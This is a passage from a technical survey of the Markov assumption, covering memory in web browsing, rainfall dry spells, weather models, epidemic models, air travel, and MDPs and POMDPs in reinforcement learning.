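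| Wikigame, topics | 25 | 10.8 million | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wikispeedia, topics | 15 | 259,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MSNBC, topics | 17 | 4.3 million | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Order 0 cannot be right for articles. It assumes that the current article does not help to predict the next one, but players move by clicking links on the current article. The data could not support even one step of memory, because the first-order table has 130 billion entries and players visited each article only 30 times on average. Singer and colleagues recognise this and call the first-order model plausible for articles. But a method that misses the effect of the current article would also miss any effect of the previous one, so the order-0 result is not evidence that users lack memory.

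They conclude that people remember their browsing patterns at the level of topics. The selected orders do not show this either, because merging articles into topics can create memory even if clicks between articles are first-order Markov. For example, a player who moves from Geography to Science is more likely to be reading about climate than about quantum mechanics, and so more likely to return to Geography at the next click. Pooling users with different interests can also create memory, as with the two coins earlier. The finding that a first-order model of topics is incomplete still stands.

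Part of the trouble with modelling clicks between articles is that the parameter count includes clicks that no link allows. Petrović and Scholtes (2020), in *Learning the Markov order of paths in a network*, point out that this makes AIC and BIC penalise longer memory too heavily. They experimented on random networks with 100 nodes and 350 two-way links. A second-order transition table for 100 states has 990,000 free entries, but the links in such a network allow only about 5,000.

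Even with the correct parameter count, the methods needed very different amounts of data to find a true order of 2 in all 500 trials. The likelihood-ratio test needed over five times as much as a Bayesian method, AIC almost 20 times and BIC more than 140 times. With a 5% threshold, the likelihood-ratio test also chose too high an order in more than half the trials at some sample sizes, which casts doubt on the chi-squared approximation. However, the comparison gave the Bayesian method an advantage, because Petrović and Scholtes drew their test processes from the same uniform distribution that this method assumes.

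Another way to reduce the penalty is to use a model with fewer parameters. *Linear Additive Markov Processes* (2017) describes a model that picks one of the last $k$ states according to fixed weights, then draws the next state from that state's row of a single transition matrix. For $n$ states it has $n^2+k$ parameters, so with 26 states and three steps of memory it has 679, compared with 439,400 for a full third-order chain. It cannot represent every chain of order $k$, but with two steps of memory it can represent some processes that no first-order chain can.

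### Memory between particular states

A single order for the whole process can hide the fact that memory matters only in some states. *Towards Markov-State Holography* (Zhao, Makarov and Godec, 2025) presents a method for locating this memory. For each pair of observed states $j$ and $i$, the method calculates the probability of going from $j$ to $i$ after each possible history of length $k$. It then plots these probabilities as a histogram, weighting each history by how often it occurs.

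In the weather table, with one day of history, the histogram for the wet-to-wet transition has a bar at 0.70 with weight 0.6 and another at 0.45 with weight 0.4. If yesterday made no difference, there would be a single bar at 0.60. Lengthening the history adds and moves bars until the histogram stops changing, and the length at which it stops shows how many days of history affect that transition.

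Zhao and colleagues demonstrate this on a seven-state chain that an observer sees as three states, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Both $a$ and $c$ always lead to $b$, so history doesn't affect the next step from either. The step out of $b$ does depend on history, but its histogram barely changes beyond five steps of history. Because each observed probability is an average of hidden ones, the hidden probabilities must span at least the range of the histogram's bars.

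Short records cause false spreading in the estimated probabilities, because histories that appear only a few times give poor estimates. Zhao and colleagues expect these estimates to cluster around one value, whereas hidden paths produce separate peaks that change with the length of the history. The method also ignores how long the system stays in each state, so it cannot detect memory that affects only waiting times.

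### Continuous measurements and chosen actions

None of these methods works directly for measurements such as blood glucose, because the same value rarely recurs, so there are no counts to compare. Decision-making data add another complication, because what happens next also depends on the action taken. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act, usually assumes a Markov decision process (MDP). This is a Markov chain with rewards, whose transitions depend on the agent's actions.

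Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, designed a test for this setting. Write $X_t$ for the measurements and action at time $t$, and $S_{t+1}$ for the next measurements. If the process is Markov, what $X_t$ fails to predict about the future is unrelated to what it fails to reveal about the past. For any functions $g$ and $h$,

$$E\big[\{g(S_{t+1})-E[g(S_{t+1})\mid X_t]\}\,\{h(X_{t-1})-E[h(X_{t-1})\mid X_t]\}\big]=0.$$

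The weather table illustrates this, with wet days coded as 1 and dry days as 0. If today is wet, the forecast for tomorrow is 0.6, so the forward error is 0.4 if tomorrow is wet and −0.6 if it is dry. Yesterday was also wet for 60% of wet days, so the backward error takes the same two values. Over all 150 days, the product of the two errors averages 0.047. Under the Markov property, this average would be zero, give or take about 0.016.

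For continuous data the procedure is as follows.

1. Divide the recorded trajectories into three groups.
2. On two of the groups, train random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One forest predicts the next measurements from the present ones and the action, and the other works backwards to the previous measurements and action.
3. On the remaining group, multiply the forward errors by the backward errors and average the products. Repeat with each group in turn, and with forward errors up to eight steps later.
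4. Do this for 100 random pairs of sine and cosine functions of the measurements, because two quantities can be dependent even if their raw errors are uncorrelated.
5. Take the largest average, scaled for sample size, and reject the Markov property if it exceeds what simulated random noise with the same covariances would rarely produce.

Using two forests makes the test less sensitive to their mistakes. For a Markov process, the average product is zero if either the forward or the backward predictions are right. The backward case requires that whoever chose the recorded actions used only the current state.

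To choose an order, Shi and colleagues first test whether the latest measurements alone can serve as the state. If the test rejects this, they add the previous measurements and action and test again, stopping at the first order that the test does not reject. If it rejects every order up to a set maximum, they conclude that the process is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state.

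They applied this to eight weeks of hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The measurements were blood glucose, carbohydrates eaten and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. With a 1% threshold, the procedure stopped at order 4. They also used three patients' records to learn a dosing policy at each order and estimated its return, or total discounted reward, from the other three patients' records. A return closer to zero means better control of blood glucose. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) repeats the analysis and adds a later test by Zhou and colleagues, which replaces the forests with neural networks.

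| Order | p-value, Shi and colleagues | p-value, Zhou and colleagues | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −90.8 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −57.5 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.030 | −63.8 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.240 | −52.6 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.243 | −56.2 |

At the 5% threshold used in the survey, both tests select order 4, which also has the best return of the ten orders tried. But Shi considers the later test more reliable, because the earlier one sometimes rejects true models too often. At the original 1% threshold, the later test would have stopped at order 3 at the latest. The returns do not establish which order is best, since order 2 did better than order 3 and orders 6 to 10 ranged from −54.9 to −65.1 with no clear trend. The data strongly support using more than the last hour, but the choice of four hours over two rests on a difference in return smaller than the one between orders 2 and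 3.

Shi and colleagues also tested a simulated process that is not Markov at any finite order. A tiger stays behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens hears the correct side 70% of the time. As with the two coins, every earlier report adds evidence. With a 10% threshold, the test rejected orders 1 to 10 well over half the time in almost all settings, though less often at higher orders. When they added the tiger's position to the state, the test rejected about as often as expected by chance. A failure to reject on a short record may therefore reflect too little data rather than a sufficient state.

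### Detectable memory and harmful memory

Whether a test rejects depends on both the strength of the memory and the length of the record. If earlier observations add $I$ bits of information per step, $G$ grows by about $2I\ln 2$ with each step. In a two-state chain where they add only a thousandth of a bit, the test would reject at the 5% threshold in about four out of five records of 7,000 steps. With enough data, a sufficiently general test will reject any model that is not exactly right.

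With little data, a model with too little memory can predict better than the correct one, because each estimated parameter adds about $1/(2N\ln 2)$ bits per step to the loss on new data. In the weather example, the two extra parameters of the second-order model add $1.44/N$ bits, while knowing yesterday's weather reduces the loss by 0.042 bits. With less than roughly 35 days of data, the first-order model should therefore predict better on average. Holstein and Kantz (2009), in *Optimal Markov approximations and generalized embeddings*, choose the length of memory by balancing the error from estimating more parameters against the error from leaving out memory.

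The same calculation helps explain the website results. If every row of the table is in use, moving from order 2 to order 3 is justified only if the extra memory provides at least about 0.16 bits of information per click for Wikispeedia, 0.03 for Wikigame and 0.016 for MSNBC. Held-out prediction selected order 3 only for MSNBC, which had the lowest threshold. The differences in selected order may therefore reflect the amount of data as much as how people browse.

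In *Wikipedia Reader Navigation*, Arora, Gerlach and colleagues (2022) compared real reading paths from Wikipedia's server logs in eight languages with paths generated by a first-order model. Each artificial path had the same first article and length as a real one. The differences between real and artificial paths were statistically significant, as expected with about 800 million paths in English alone, but most were small. For each article, they also measured how much knowing the article a reader came from helps predict the one they visit next, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer than 10% of articles scored above 0.1, and fewer than 0.1% scored above 0.6.

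How much the missing memory mattered depended on the task. Second-order models trained on real or artificial paths were scored on predicting the next article by averaging one divided by the rank that each model gave to the article actually chosen. In English, training on artificial rather than real paths reduced this score from 0.369 to 0.325, or by 12%. Even paths that followed links completely at random worked almost as well as real ones for sorting articles by topic, scoring 0.625 against 0.628, but they were nearly useless for predicting the next article, with a score of 0.017.

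Wikipedia's public click counts leave out links with ten or fewer clicks, to protect privacy. Arora and colleagues suggest that this omission hurts prediction more than ignoring memory does. Their scores for next-article prediction support this only in Polish and Persian. In the other six languages, ignoring memory hurt prediction more than the omission did.

Averages over all paths also understate the effect of memory on long ones. Three quarters of the English paths consist of a single click between two articles, which a first-order model reproduces correctly whatever readers remember. The distance in meaning between the first article and later ones differed by less than 10% for up to four clicks, but by more on the rare paths that went beyond five. Memory may matter more for other questions. Meiss, Gonçalves and colleagues (2010), in *Agents, Bookmarks and Clicks*, studied the traffic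 of a thousand users and found patterns, including session size, that Markovian models could not reproduce.

A low score on a test of memory does not guarantee that a memoryless agent will do well. Mysore (2025), in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a Markov Violation Score based on partial correlations, which measure the linear relation between two variables after accounting for others. For $d$ variables and lags of up to $K$ steps, it is

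$$\text{MVS}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\sum_{k=2}^{K}(k-1)\,|r_{ijk}|\,(-\ln p_{ijk})}{d^2\sum_{k=2}^{K}(k-1)},$$

where $r_{ijk}$ is the partial correlation between variables $i$ and $j$ at a lag of $k$ steps and $p_{ijk}$ is its p-value. The sum in the numerator includes only statistically significant correlations. Because p-values shrink as data accumulate, a longer record of the same process gives a higher score, so scores are comparable only between records of similar length.

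Mysore tested the score on simulated control tasks, including CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Hiding the pole's angular velocity raised the score and greatly reduced the agent's rewards, while hiding the cart's position made little difference. Adding noise that persisted from one step to the next also raised the score and lowered rewards. Strong noise that was independent at each step made the agent fail, but the score stayed near zero.

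Mysore takes this to mean that independent noise often leaves the first-order structure intact, but in general it does not. The weather sensor's errors were independent, yet older reports still helped to predict the next one. A likelier explanation is that heavy noise makes each earlier observation nearly useless by itself, so no single correlation stands out, even though many observations together could still reveal the pole's angle. Some of the reward may also be lost even to an agent with perfect memory, because noise destroys information.

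## Memoryless models of weather, epidemics and travel

Memoryless models of rain, disease and air travel often give correct long-run averages, but they predict the timing of events less reliably and can be badly wrong about a single dry spell, patient or passenger.

### Wet days, dry days and droughts

In *A Markov chain model for daily rainfall occurrence at Tel Aviv*, Gabriel and Neumann (1962) found that a two-state Markov chain fitted the city's daily records and accounted for the lengths of its wet and dry spells. Such chains are still standard in weather generators, programs that simulate long weather records for studies of crops, rivers and floods.

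Markov chains for rainfall also produce too few extreme dry spells. Doizé, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *A duration-augmented binary Markov chain for rainfall occurrence with long dry spells*, trace this observation to a 1964 study of the Canadian prairies. In a two-state chain, a dry spell has the same chance of ending each day however long it has lasted. Statisticians call this chance a hazard rate, the chance that something ends in the next moment given that it has not ended so far. In spring records from Palermo, Doizé and colleagues found that it fell from about 0.2 after one dry day to about 0.1 after five and 0.05 after 30 to 40.

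An invented hazard rate can illustrate the effect on droughts. It linearly interpolates between the Palermo figures, reaches 0.05 on day 35 and stays there. With this rate, dry spells last 9.2 days on average. A two-state chain fitted to these spells has a constant hazard rate of 0.109.

| | Falling hazard rate | Two-state chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average dry spell (days) | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Chance that a spell exceeds 30 days | 5.7% | 3.1% |
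| Chance that a spell exceeds 60 days | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Expected further days after 60 dry days | 20 | 9.2 |

The chain matches the average length of a dry spell, and if it also matches the average length of a wet spell, it matches the share of dry days. But it underestimates the frequency of two-month droughts by a factor of twelve. A chain of order $k$ has the same problem with longer spells, because its hazard rate is constant once a spell has lasted $k$ days.

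Doizé and colleagues instead expand the state to include the number of days since the current spell began. This restores the Markov property if the length of one spell does not help predict the length of the next, and the Palermo data were consistent with that. Estimating a separate hazard rate for every duration would require too many parameters, so they derive the rates from a four-parameter distribution for dry spells and a three-parameter one for wet spells.

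They fitted this model to records from about 200 stations in southern Europe, from 1945 onwards. The two-state chain often described dry spells adequately in summer, and around Romania and Bulgaria in other seasons. Elsewhere a test of fit commonly rejected the chain, but the new model passed at most of the stations where the chain failed. The hazard rate does not always fall. In Belgrade in spring, it dropped for a few days and then rose, so long dry spells became more likely to end.

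Seasonal change may explain some of the decline in Palermo. Doizé and colleagues assign each spell to the season in which it starts, and a spring spell that has lasted 40 days has often continued into the dry Sicilian summer. A chain whose transition probabilities change with the date could reproduce that part of the decline without tracking how long a spell has lasted. Seasonal change is a less convincing explanation for autumn, because the hazard rate still fell from 0.23 on the first day to about 0.13 by day 27, even though the rainy season was approaching.

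### One past atmosphere or two

Weather models trained on past data also step forward from a present state, but their state describes the whole atmosphere. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced a Google DeepMind model that predicts hundreds of variables around the globe for ten days ahead. It outperformed the most accurate conventional systems that issue a single forecast on 90% of 1,380 targets. According to *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026), the model takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and then uses that prediction as an input for the next step.

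Several newer models keep this second-order design. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) writes the probability of a whole forecast as

$$p(X^{1:T}\mid X^0,X^{-1})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(X^t\mid X^{t-1},X^{t-2}),$$

where each $X^t$ is the global weather at one six-hour step. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) conditions on two six-hour windows, some of whose variables are hourly. *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026) uses a second-order model for simulations lasting decades. *Timestep-Conditioned Transformers for Global Weather Forecasting* (2026) manages with one past state.

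Two things probably explain why so little history is enough. The state includes winds as well as temperature and pressure, so it already contains the velocities that van Kampen's walker lacked. Weather services also produce the state by data assimilation, which corrects an earlier forecast with new measurements, much as an observer updates a belief state. The latest state therefore already contains much of the information from older measurements.

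Experiments that compare one input state with two mostly find small gains from the second. In *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026), two states gave slightly lower errors than one across variables, but the differences were usually not statistically significant over 158 forecasts. The developers kept two because they improved forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather, but judged one "probably acceptable for many applications". *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) found that a second state made forecasts more stable at longer lead times. In *Njord* (2026), an ocean model, two states were broadly better than one, especially for sea ice, but the one-state version also received fewer time steps of the external conditions that drive the ocean,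 which may explain some of the difference.

Adding more past time steps to a model's input soon stops improving weather forecasts. *Mesh Interpolation Graph Network for Dynamic and Spatially Irregular Global Weather Forecasting* (2025), which forecasts conditions at weather stations, found that a fourth time step brought most models only marginal gains. *Exploring the role of input data on hail nowcast skill* (2026) compared two, four, six and eight steps for short-range hail forecasts. The average losses were 0.01482, 0.01466, 0.01449 and 0.01460, so the loss with six steps was only about 2% lower than with two. The amount of training data mattered more, since models with two steps and six years of data always beat models with eight steps and three years.

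Past states should matter more when a model's current state omits more of the system. *GraphCast-Mamba* (2026) applies Mori and Zwanzig's argument to weather models, whose variables omit processes that affect the ones they include. *Predictor-Driven Diffusion for Spatiotemporal Generation* (2026) tested a simpler system after removing its small-scale detail. A model with one input step produced monotonous patterns, while one with five reproduced the large-scale variability. *ForcingDAS* (2026) found that training a model to forecast from clean past frames helped little with a simulated fluid whose full state was visible, but helped clearly with radar images and a four-variable slice of the atmosphere.

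### How long people stay infectious

Standard epidemic models sort people into compartments. In the SIR model these are susceptible, infectious and recovered, and the SEIR model adds a latent stage for people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. People leave each stage at a constant rate, so the time they spend there has an exponential distribution. If the average infectious period is a week, 13% of patients in the model recover within a day and 5% are still infectious after three weeks, a much wider spread than in most real infections.

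Wearing, Rohani and Keeling (2005), in *Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases*, studied how this assumption affects predictions. They divided the infectious stage into $n$ steps that a patient passes through in order, leaving each at $n$ times the original rate. The average duration stays the same, but individual durations vary less as $n$ grows, and in the limit everyone is infectious for equally long. The model remains Markov because its state now includes how far the infection has progressed.

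Suppose people become infectious as soon as they are infected, stay infectious for a week on average, and each infect an average of five others when everyone is susceptible (a basic reproduction number, $R_0$, of 5). Early in the outbreak, cases grow 55-fold in a week if infectious periods are exponentially distributed and 143-fold if they all last exactly a week. In Wearing and colleagues' comparison, the exponential model's peak was about 56% as high as the fixed-period model's, and its epidemic lasted almost twice as long. Yet in both models, 99.3% of people eventually catch the disease.

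Early in a real outbreak, analysts usually work in the other direction, from the observed growth rate to $R_0$. Let $\lambda$ be the growth rate, $1/\sigma$ the average latent period in $m$ steps, and $1/\gamma$ the average infectious period in $n$ steps. Then

$$R_0=\frac{\lambda\left(1+\dfrac{\lambda}{\sigma m}\right)^{m}}{\gamma\left[1-\left(1+\dfrac{\lambda}{\gamma n}\right)^{-n}\right]}.$$

For example, suppose that cases grow at a rate of 100 per year, which means that they double every 2.5 days, and that each stage lasts a week on average. The formula gives these estimates of $R_0$:

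| Steps per stage | Without a latent period | With a latent period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 13.4 |
| Unlimited (fixed) | 2.2 | 15.3 |

The error changes direction because the latent and infectious periods have opposite effects. With fixed infectious periods, people pass on the disease an average of 3.5 days after becoming infectious. The average is seven days under the exponential assumption, where long-lasting cases cause much of the transmission. Because transmission is faster with fixed infectious periods, each person needs to infect fewer others to produce the same growth. An exponential latent period, however, lets some people become infectious almost at once, so replacing it with a fixed one means that each person must infect more others. At the growth rate in the table, this second effect is larger. If vaccination blocks transmission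 completely, stopping the disease requires vaccinating a fraction $1-1/R_0$ of the population, which is 88% under the exponential assumption and 93% with fixed periods.

Wearing and colleagues also used data from an influenza outbreak in an English boarding school. Based on the outbreak's early growth, a two-step SEIR model gives an $R_0$ of 16.9. The formula for an SIR model gives 3.4, although the paper prints 4.38. Most of the gap between 3.4 and 16.9 comes from adding a latent period, since an exponential SEIR model with the same average durations would give 12.5. When they fitted the models to the whole outbreak, the curves looked similar, but the estimates were 3.74 for the SIR model and 35.9 for the SEIR model. The higher estimate is implausible for influenza and depended heavily on how many days of data they used. The outbreak is therefore better evidence that a single epidemic curve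 determines $R_0$ poorly than it is for either estimate.

The exponential assumption also exaggerates the benefit of isolating patients. Isolating everyone who is still infectious after seven days removes 37% of all infectious time if infectious periods are exponentially distributed with an average of seven days, but none if every patient recovers on day seven.

### When memory leaves the steady state unchanged

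Some diseases persist because people can catch them again after recovering. The SIS (susceptible–infected–susceptible) model describes such diseases, and in its network version each node is a person and infection spreads along links. In *Equivalence between non-Markovian and Markovian dynamics in epidemic spreading processes*, Starnini, Gleeson and Boguñá asked whether a memoryless model can reproduce the long-run share of infected people when the times between infection attempts do not follow an exponential distribution.

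They found that it can if it uses an effective infection rate, the average hazard rate of transmission over all links between an infected and a susceptible person. They simulated infection attempts with timing that ranged from highly irregular to almost periodic on four kinds of network. For each network, the infected shares all fell on nearly the same curve when plotted against the effective rate.

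The result has two conditions. First, recovery must be memoryless, because otherwise a neighbour's state can help predict when a person will recover. For example, an infected neighbour with no other contacts must have caught the disease from this person, who has therefore probably been infected for longer. Second, the timing of an infected person's attempts to infect others must be measured from their own infection and must not depend on their neighbours' states.

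Feng, Cai and colleagues studied the second condition in *Equivalence and its invalidation between non-Markovian and Markovian spreading dynamics* (2019), using a mean-field theory, which ignores correlations between neighbours. In this theory, the effective rate is the average number of attempts an infected person makes to infect each neighbour before recovering. Suppose recovery is memoryless and takes a week on average. Attempts at random moments, once a week on average, give an effective rate of 1. Attempts exactly every seven days give $e^{-1}+e^{-2}+\dots\approx 0.58$, because many people recover before the first one. A memoryless model of the seven-day case should therefore use an effective rate of 0.58, even though the average interval between attempts is the same.

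The theory ignores correlations, so under it the equivalence holds for any distribution of recovery times. But the equivalence generally fails if the clock on a link starts only when one person is infected and the other susceptible. In that case, when someone recovers, the clocks on all their links to infected neighbours restart, so their risk of reinfection depends on how long ago they recovered. No single rate can describe this unless infection attempts are memoryless.

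An approximate equivalence holds again when many people are infected and few have only a small number of contacts. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the largest errors came when few people were infected, which is when the model is most needed to judge whether a disease will persist. *Non-Markovian epidemic spreading on temporal networks* (2023) found that an equivalence can also hold, under certain conditions, when links between people appear and disappear over time.

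Models with the same steady state can reach it in different ways. For SIR epidemics, *Validity of Markovian modeling for transient memory-dependent epidemic dynamics* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) confirms that models with the same $R_0$ and starting conditions have the same final size. But a memoryless model can closely follow the whole outbreak only if the average generation time, from one infection to the next in a chain of transmission, equals the average time to removal by recovery or death. A memoryless model fitted to early data overestimates $R_0$ if the average generation time is shorter than the average removal time, and underestimates it if the generation time is longer.

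They calculated that generations were shorter for COVID-19, SARS, H1N1 influenza and smallpox, partly because people with confirmed infections were isolated. This should lead to overestimates of how many people each person infects, whereas Wearing and colleagues warned of underestimates. The predictions differ because Wearing and colleagues take the average durations as known, while the later study estimates the removal rate from the outbreak itself. During rapid growth, most infected people caught the disease recently, so few have recovered yet. Fitting a memoryless model to these data makes recovery appear slow, which raises the estimated number of people each person infects.

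### Where passengers go next

A first-order model of air travel gives every passenger in Chicago the same probabilities for their next city, whether they came from Seattle or New York. In *Memory in network flows and its effects on spreading dynamics*, Rosvall, Esquivel and colleagues (2013) compared this with a second-order model, whose state combines the present and previous cities. This increased the number of states from 413, one for each US city, to 15,368. They also studied citations between journals, patients moving between hospital wards, taxis in San Francisco and forwarded emails.

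| System | Return after two steps, first order | Return after two steps, second order | Visits reallocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 6.5% | 48% | 3.7% |
| Journals | 11% | 21% | 9.7% |
| Hospital wards | 16% | 54% | 22% |
| Taxis | 20% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Emails | 14% | 58% | 18% |

A first-order model misses the most common feature of air travel: people go home. Including the previous city raises the modeled return rate from 3.7% to 67% in Las Vegas, where the effect is strongest, and from 1.8% to 15% in Atlanta, where many passengers change planes. Knowing the previous city reduced the uncertainty about a passenger's next destination by 1.1 bits, and knowing the city before that reduced it by only another 0.3 bits.

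The last column of the table shows how much a ranking by number of visits changes. The rankings differ because real trips and citation trails are short, and the two models extend them differently. If the data were one endless journey, both models would rank every place identically, because pair counts determine the share of time a chain spends in each state. In the first-order model, a reader who goes from an ecology journal to *Science* may well continue to molecular biology, while in the second-order model they tend to return to ecology. Specialised journals therefore gain visits in the second-order model, and multidisciplinary ones lose them. The second-order ranking is also harder to manipulate. Removing *Ecology*'s citations to *Science* and *PNAS* improves its position in both rankings, but only a third as much in the second-order one.

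The errors in passengers' routes hardly affected a simulated epidemic. With an $R_0$ of 1.3, the epidemic peaked on day 160 in the first-order model and day 166 in the second-order model, with uncertainties of eight or nine days, and the final share of people infected differed by less than 0.0001. With an $R_0$ of 2, the peaks came on days 62 and 64. Information about a traveller's earlier route is lost at each transmission, because the traveller can infect anyone in the city and the newly infected person's next trip does not depend on where the traveller came from.

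Memory had a larger effect when Rosvall and colleagues kept only short return trips, delaying the peak significantly. Memory also greatly slowed a simulated rumour spreading by email, because where people forward a message depends on who sent it to them. *Effect of Memory on the Dynamics of Random Walks on Networks* (2014) reports that earlier studies also found that memory tends to slow spreading.

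### Averages, timing and single paths

In all three cases, the largest errors are in predictions of single paths, such as one long drought, one patient's isolation or one passenger's return. Fitting a memoryless model does not ensure that these predictions are accurate. Errors in timing depend on how much individual histories affect later events. These histories matter when a patient's time since infection determines when others catch the disease, but much less when passengers mix in each city.

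A memoryless model reliably reproduces long-run averages only if the analyst fits it to those averages. The rainfall chain matches the share of dry days because its transition counts contain that share. An epidemic model matches the final size if it has the right $R_0$, but at the start of an outbreak an analyst has to infer $R_0$ from timing. Feng and colleagues found in simulations that the memoryless estimate is roughly $R_0$ raised to the power $\eta^{-1.55}$, where $\eta$ is the generation time divided by the removal time. If $\eta$ is 0.8, a true $R_0$ of 2 is estimated as 2.7, and the model predicts that 91% of the population will catch the disease instead of 80%.

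## What the Markov assumption gives a decision maker and what hidden state costs

Ignoring useful history makes forecasts less accurate and may reduce a decision maker's reward. A small loss of accuracy can accompany a large loss of reward. If the state has the Markov property, ignoring the history before it reduces neither accuracy nor reward.

### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

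In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define a Markov decision process by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for that move, and a discount factor $\gamma$. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The agent aims to maximise this discounted total, called the return, on average.

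A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may use the whole history $h$ of states and actions. Let $V(h)$ be the highest expected return available after history $h$. The agent receives a reward now and then faces the same kind of problem with a longer history, so

$$V(h)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid h,a)\,\big[r(h,a,s')+\gamma V(h,a,s')\big].$$

This is true of any process, but it has a separate unknown for every history.

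The Markov property removes nearly all of these unknowns. Suppose first that the task ends after a fixed number of steps. At the last step, the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the history only through the current state, so the best action does too, and so does its value. One step earlier, the right-hand side contains only the transition probabilities, the immediate reward and the value at the last step, and again only the current state matters. The same argument works all the way back to the start. If the task never ends, rewards more than $N$ steps away add at most $\gamma^N r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ to the return, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This shrinks to nothing as $N$ grows, so the number of steps left stops mattering. The result is the Bellman equation:

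$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

The Bellman optimality equation has one unknown per state. Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives an optimal policy that doesn't depend on history or time and needs no random choice. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) cites the general theorem that, in discounted problems with a single objective, policies that use the full history can do no better than policies that use only the current state.

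For example, suppose a machine is either sound or worn. Running a sound machine earns 10 and leaves it worn with probability 0.5. Running a worn machine earns 4 and leaves it worn. A repair costs 2, takes one step and makes the machine sound. With $\gamma=0.9$, the Bellman equation gives a value of 62.8 for a sound machine and 54.5 for a worn one. Running a worn machine once more and repairing it at the next step is worth only 4 + 0.9 × 54.5 = 53.0, so the owner should repair it at once, however long it has been worn. Over the first ten steps the owner could meet 17,710 different histories and choose either action after each, but only four deterministic policies use the current state alone, and one of them is optimal.

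### Rewards that depend on the past

The derivation assumed that both transitions and rewards are Markov. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that Markov rewards cannot express every task. This holds whether tasks are specified as sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies or rankings of trajectories. For example, such rewards cannot express the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, if the state is only the agent's position. The position does not show which way the agent has been going.

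A smaller example shows how the Bellman equation prevents rewards from expressing some tasks. An agent visits two states and must choose action 1 in either state and action 2 in the other. A reward that expresses this task must make both acceptable policies optimal. But then both actions are optimal in both states, so choosing action 1 twice is also optimal, even though the task forbids it.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these limits apply to rewards that are Markov in the same state as the environment. Adding the grid agent's latest direction to its state removes the problem, because a penalty for turning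 then expresses the task.

A reward machine adds such information systematically, using a finite set of internal states and changing state when certain events occur. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' example, an agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on decorations. Entering the office earns 1 if the agent has the coffee and 0 otherwise. The reward is therefore not Markov in the agent's position alone, but it is Markov in the position combined with the machine's state, which is either "no coffee yet" or "has coffee". The agent can then use ordinary learning methods on a problem with twice as many states. Because its states are finite, a reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited a room.

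### When the agent cannot see the state

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) defines a POMDP as an MDP plus a set of observations, the probability of each observation in each state, and an initial state distribution. The environment is still Markov, but the sequence of observations, like the weather sensor's reports, usually is not.

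A belief state restores the Bellman equation, but computing it requires the transition probabilities. A learning agent does not have these, so it usually relies on a simpler summary of the past. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives two conditions under which decisions based on a summary can be as good as decisions based on the full history. Together with the next action, the summary must predict both the expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. A window of recent observations generally fails these conditions.

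The second condition is the Markov property, which is not enough by itself. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, give the example of a summary that never changes. Its current value perfectly predicts its next one but gives no information about rewards.

### The corridor task

The corridor task, usually called the T-maze, is a standard test of memory. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) attributes it to Bakker (2001). A cue at the start of a corridor shows whether the reward will be up or down at the far end. The cue then disappears, and every part of the corridor looks the same until the agent reaches the junction and has to turn.

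Suppose that both cues are equally likely, and a forecaster watches an expert who always turns the correct way. A forecaster who has forgotten the cue still predicts every step along the corridor perfectly and loses one bit at the junction. The average loss is 0.1 bits per step if the task takes 10 steps, and 0.001 bits if it takes 1,000. But an agent that acts on this forecast turns the correct way only half the time in both cases.

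The bound of $I/k$ on the average prediction loss of a model with a window of $k$ steps therefore does not limit the loss of reward. The cue supplies only one bit of shared information $I$, so a long enough window makes $I/k$ arbitrarily small, even if the window is still too short to reach back to the cue. The total prediction loss over the episode does limit the loss of reward. When that total is one bit, Pinsker's inequality allows the success rate to fall by up to 59 percentage points, and it falls by 50.

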